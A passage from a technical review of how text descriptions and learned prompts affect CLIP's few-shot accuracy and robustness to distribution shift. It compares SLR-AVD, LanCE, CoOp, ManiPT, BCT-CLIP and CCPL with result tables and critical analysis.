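With 16 images per class, SLR-AVD beats the ordinary linear classifier by 3.9 points ID and 7.1 points OOD. SLR-AVD with 16 images per class has nearly the same ID accuracy as the linear classifier with 32, but it still leads by 4.4 points OOD, so it is clearly more robust. Both are less accurate OOD than the zero-shot classifiers, which use no labeled images.

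Averaging the learned weights with the zero-shot weights, as in WiSE-FT, removes most of the difference between the linear classifier and SLR-AVD. The averaged linear classifier has the same ID accuracy as SLR-AVD alone and 5.4 points higher OOD accuracy. Averaging also improves SLR-AVD, which then leads by 0.35 points OOD, about the same as the 0.37-point lead of its zero-shot starting point. Under shift, learning from descriptors therefore adds almost nothing beyond the better starting point. Both averaged results use the mixing share with the best OOD score for each method, so they are slightly optimistic.

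The starting point depends heavily on the templates. The descriptors alone scored 65.89% on ImageNet, 2.9 points below the seven templates, and averaged 4.2 points below them on the shifted sets, even though each descriptor included the class name. The descriptors helped only when the template vector for each class received extra weight.

Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned the image encoder after selecting the texts. With four images per class and weight averaging, this beat standard fine-tuning by 1.6 points on ImageNet and 0.6 points on the shifted sets. They didn't test random texts as features. The closest control is from Gare and colleagues, who compared real attributes with random strings and found that the real attributes did better.

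### Do descriptions hide the domain?

Feng and colleagues explain SLR-AVD's robustness with information theory. Let $H$ be an image's features, $Y$ its class and $D$ the dataset it comes from. The mutual information $I(H;D)$ measures how much the features reveal about the dataset. Good features should reveal the class but not the dataset, which one can express as

$$\max_H\; I(H;Y)-\lambda\, I(H;D).$$

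To test this, they used CIFAR-10 and two later test sets with the same classes, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. They estimated mutual information with SMILE, which trains a network to distinguish matching pairs (such as an image's features and its true dataset) from mismatched ones. By this estimate, affinities with descriptors contain almost as much information about the class as the image vectors do, but much less about the dataset.

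A lower estimate doesn't necessarily mean that the information is gone. If the texts span the space of image vectors, one can recover the image vector $z$ exactly from its affinities. With the text vectors as the rows of a matrix $U$, the affinities are $h=Uz$, and

$$z=(U^\top U)^{-1}U^\top h .$$

In that case, the true mutual information with the dataset is identical for $h$ and $z$. Spanning 512 dimensions takes at least 512 texts, and some of the CIFAR-10 tests used 1,000 descriptors (100 per class). The estimate may instead show that the dataset is harder for the network to predict from affinities. That could still help a classifier that uses only a few affinities, but it is a weaker claim.

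Affinities with the class-name prompts alone contained even less information about the dataset than affinities with descriptors, so descriptors are not the most domain-independent choice. But the class-name affinities also contained less information about the class. The three datasets are very similar collections of small photographs, so features that don't distinguish between them might still distinguish photos from drawings.

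### Making a concept classifier ignore the domain

*Explaining Domain Shifts in Language* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2025) suggests the opposite. It studies concept bottleneck models, which classify an image using only its scores for a list of concepts, such as "red color" or "round shape". As in SLR-AVD, each score is the affinity between the image and a text, and a linear layer predicts the class from the scores. A model trained on photographs may learn that apples are red and shiny, which fails on a pencil sketch.

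Their method, LanCE (language-guided concept erasing), uses text to simulate other kinds of images. GPT-3.5 lists about 200 visual domains, such as "sculpture" and "stained glass". For each domain $d$ and class $y$, the method subtracts the vector of "a photo of an apple" from that of "a sketch of an apple", for example, to get a shift vector $\Delta_{d,y}$. If $v_k$ is class $k$'s weight vector, meaning the weighted sum of its concept vectors, the extra penalty is

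$$L_{\text{domain}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{d,\,y}\ \sum_k\big|\langle v_k,\Delta_{d,y}\rangle\big| .$$

The penalty is zero when no class score changes as the text moves from one domain to another. A classifier can meet this condition and still use color. Suppose the move from photo to sketch lowers the score for "red color" by 0.05 and raises the score for "round shape" by 0.01. An apple classifier with weights of 1 and 5 on these concepts incurs no penalty, because the two changes cancel. The penalty is stricter than necessary because it also counts changes that affect all class scores equally, which don't alter the prediction.

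The table shows ID and OOD accuracy for ViT-L/14, separated by a slash. Each model was trained on photographs and tested on another kind of image. The concepts are attributes written by people.

| Test | Zero-shot CLIP | Linear, on image vectors | Linear, on concept scores | Concept scores with LanCE's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, paintings | 62.21 / 52.77 | 82.00 / 61.40 | 78.51 / 50.54 | 78.70 / 55.53 |
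| Animals, clipart | 95.70 / 90.26 | 97.11 / 86.75 | 95.69 / 81.91 | 95.71 / 83.72 |
| Animals, sculptures | 91.26 / 82.05 | 96.81 / 74.40 | 96.66 / 70.44 | 96.77 / 75.76 |
| Vehicles, 3D renders | 71.82 / 66.29 | 93.68 / 63.81 | 92.21 / 60.64 | 92.59 / 63.51 |

The penalty raises OOD accuracy by 1.8 to 5.3 points and changes ID accuracy by less than 0.4 points, so it increases effective robustness. The OOD gains are similar, at 3.4 to 5.4 points, when a language model writes the concepts.

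However, the concept classifier without the penalty has lower OOD accuracy than the linear classifier on image vectors in all four tests. For animals and sculptures, the two classifiers have nearly equal ID accuracy, but the concept classifier is 4 points worse OOD. This conflicts with the idea that affinities with descriptions are naturally less sensitive to the domain. SLR-AVD's robustness may come largely from class names, which all of its texts include and these attributes don't. Even with the penalty, the concept classifier is less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on three of the four shifted sets.

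Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the domain texts have to name the right domain. On DomainNet, their penalty raised average accuracy over five shifted styles by 2.4 points. When they removed every text related to those styles, such as "painting" and "cartoon", the gain fell to 1.0 point. Naming the right kind of shift matters, but about 40% of the gain doesn't depend on it.

### Learned prompts and two kinds of generalization

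Instead of learning a new classifier, CoOp (Context Optimization) learns vectors that replace the words around the class name, so the prompt for class $y$ is

$$t_y=[v_1][v_2]\cdots[v_M][\text{name of } y].$$

Zhou and colleagues usually used $M=16$ vectors, shared among all classes. Training adjusts $v_1,\dots,v_M$ to reduce the classification loss while both encoders stay frozen. Each vector has 512 numbers, so the method learns only 8,192 in total. The learned vectors don't correspond to readable words, so CoOp's prompts contain no description that a person could check.

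With 16 images per class, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by about 15 points on average over 11 datasets. Zhou and colleagues also reported that it was more robust to domain shift than zero-shot CLIP, but this depends on the prompts used for zero-shot CLIP. With ViT-B/16, later papers report that CoOp scores 71.5% on ImageNet and an average of 59.3% on ImageNet-V2, -Sketch, -A and -R. An and colleagues report 66.7% and 57.2% for zero-shot CLIP with one default template, and 68.3% and 59.5% with the 80-template ensemble. CoOp therefore beats the ensemble by about 3 points on ImageNet but is slightly worse on the four shifted datasets.

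Papers on learned prompts also use "generalization" for a different test, in which the model trains on half of a dataset's classes and is tested on the other half. The test images are usually of the same kind as the training images, and only the classes are new. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that CoOp's learned context doesn't carry over well to new classes. *Prompt Tuning for CLIP on the Pretrained Manifold* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects scores over 11 datasets, on which zero-shot CLIP averages 74.2% on new classes and CoOp 63.2%, although CoOp is 13 points better on the classes it trained on.

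CoOp can beat a default prompt on sketches of known classes and still do much worse than zero-shot CLIP on photographs of new ones, because its learned vectors only had to separate the training classes and nothing ensured that they would work with other class names. An improvement on new classes is therefore poor evidence about robustness to distribution shift. Descriptions also play a different role in the two tests, because they can supply information about a new class that the training images didn't contain.

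### Descriptions as anchors

A common remedy is to keep the learned prompts close to some fixed text. *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization* (2023) penalizes the distance between the vectors of the learned prompts and those of default prompts. *MSGCoOp* (2025) builds on that method and adds cues from a language model.

In ManiPT, the method of Yang and colleagues, the anchor for each class is the mean vector $\bar d_y$ of descriptions written by a language model. ManiPT adds learned vectors to every layer of both encoders, whose own weights stay frozen. It then averages the resulting image and text vectors with CLIP's original ones and rescales them to length one. With $f_\theta(x)$ and $g_\theta(y)$ as these final vectors, the loss for $N$ images and $C$ classes is

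$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\left[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-\langle f_\theta(x_i),f(x_i)\rangle\big)+\frac1C\sum_{y}\big(1-\langle g_\theta(y),\bar d_y\rangle\big)\right].$$

The first penalty keeps each image vector near its original position, and the second pulls each class's text vector toward its descriptions. With both penalties, the image vectors changed little on ImageNet. Their average cosine similarity to the original vectors was 0.995, compared with 0.874 without the penalties.

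*Beyond Class Tokens* (Zhuo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents BCT-CLIP, which trains new image features, rather than prompts, from descriptions. It groups GPT-3.5's descriptions of all classes into clusters of similar meaning and keeps, for each class, the three clusters that best match its training images. A small network then learns to produce three extra vectors, called property tokens, from the patches of an image. Training pulls each token toward descriptions from one of the three clusters, with the class name added, and away from descriptions of other classes. To classify a new image, BCT-CLIP compares the image's vectors with the average vectors of each class's training images and adds CLIP's zero-shot scores.

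The next table shows changes in accuracy relative to CoOp with the same encoder. Tip-Adapter-F and MaPLe don't use descriptions. Tip-Adapter-F stores the vectors of the training images and then fine-tunes them, and MaPLe learns prompts for both encoders.

| Method and encoder | ImageNet (ID) | -V2 | -Sketch | -A | -R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip-Adapter-F, ResNet-50 | +2.56 | +1.31 | +1.33 | – | – |
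| BCT-CLIP, ResNet-50 | +3.45 | +2.36 | +1.87 | – | – |
| MaPLe, ViT-B/16 | −0.79 | −0.13 | +1.16 | +1.19 | +1.77 |
| ManiPT, ViT-B/16 | +1.41 | +1.92 | +2.64 | +2.26 | +3.58 |

BCT-CLIP, which Zhuo and colleagues describe as robust, is more accurate than CoOp on both shifted sets, but its gain over CoOp is larger on ImageNet. By the formula for small changes, its effective robustness is higher than CoOp's on ImageNet-V2 only if standard models gain less than 0.68 points there for each point on ImageNet, which is unlikely because accuracy on the two sets normally moves together. On sketches, the threshold is 0.54. Tip-Adapter-F also achieves most of these gains over CoOp, and BCT-CLIP beats it by only 0.9 points on ImageNet, 1.1 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.5 on sketches.

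ManiPT shows the opposite pattern, with larger gains on every shifted set than on ImageNet, partly because CoOp is a weak baseline under shift. MaPLe also beats CoOp on three of the four shifted sets, even though its in-distribution accuracy is lower. The pattern reverses when the baseline is the template ensemble. Compared with An and colleagues' scores for that ensemble, ManiPT gains 4.6 points on ImageNet but only 2.4 on the shifted sets.

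### Replacing the anchor

Yang and colleagues tested how much the anchor's content matters by changing only its text. They report accuracy on the training classes and on new classes, averaged over 11 datasets.

| Text anchor in ManiPT | Training classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a" plus class name | 85.65 | 77.58 |
| Hand-written templates | 85.70 | 77.80 |
| Descriptions | 85.82 | 78.67 |

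With descriptions, accuracy on new classes is 78.7%, which is 1.1 points higher than with a single default prompt. Without the two penalties and the averaging with CLIP's original vectors, it was 64.2%. More than nine tenths of the improvement from 64.2% to 78.7% therefore remains when the anchor contains no information about appearance. Hand-written templates add only 0.2 points to the single prompt, so averaging several texts probably doesn't explain the 1.1-point gain, and the content of the descriptions may make a small difference. Yang and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison on the shifted ImageNet sets.

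BCT-CLIP has no comparable test. On ImageNet, adding the property tokens raised accuracy from 65.09% with the ordinary image vectors alone to 66.40%. But the tokens also add information from image patches and more trainable weights, either of which could raise accuracy without descriptions. Using one token instead of three lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The three tokens were also 10 to 13 degrees apart on average, a cosine similarity of about 0.98, so they probably don't represent three very different properties. Training the tokens toward default prompts would show whether the descriptions matter.

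*Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation* (Sang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates two uses of descriptions. Its method, CCPL, adds a description anchor to CoOp's training. At test time, CCPL also mixes in scores, weighted by $\alpha$, from a zero-shot classifier built from the same descriptions. Only EuroSAT, the satellite dataset, had real descriptions, such as "dense tree canopy" for a forest. The model trained on four images per class.

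| Version, on EuroSAT | Training classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 79.8 | 56.3 |
| Anchor in training only | 79.9 | 56.6 |
| Description scores at test time only, $\alpha=0.1$ | 79.6 | 58.8 |
| Both, $\alpha=0.1$ | 79.7 | 60.6 |
| Both, $\alpha=0.4$ | 75.6 | 66.1 |

The anchor alone adds 0.3 points on new classes, while the description scores alone add 2.5. Giving those scores more weight helps further on new classes but loses 4 points on the training classes. This suggests that descriptions help here mainly by keeping a zero-shot classifier as part of the final one, much as weight averaging does for SLR-AVD. A default prompt might have the same effect, but Sang and colleagues didn't test one on EuroSAT.

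The results on textures support that suspicion. The texture "concepts" only restated the class name, as in "braided texture" and "braided surface pattern", yet CCPL still raised the harmonic mean of accuracy on training and new classes by 0.6 points in one run and 3.9 in another, compared with 2.9 on EuroSAT. The difference between the two texture runs shows how uncertain these figures are, especially the EuroSAT figure, which comes from a single run. On pet breeds, where phrases such as "Siamese cat texture" describe nothing useful, the harmonic mean fell by 0.1 points.
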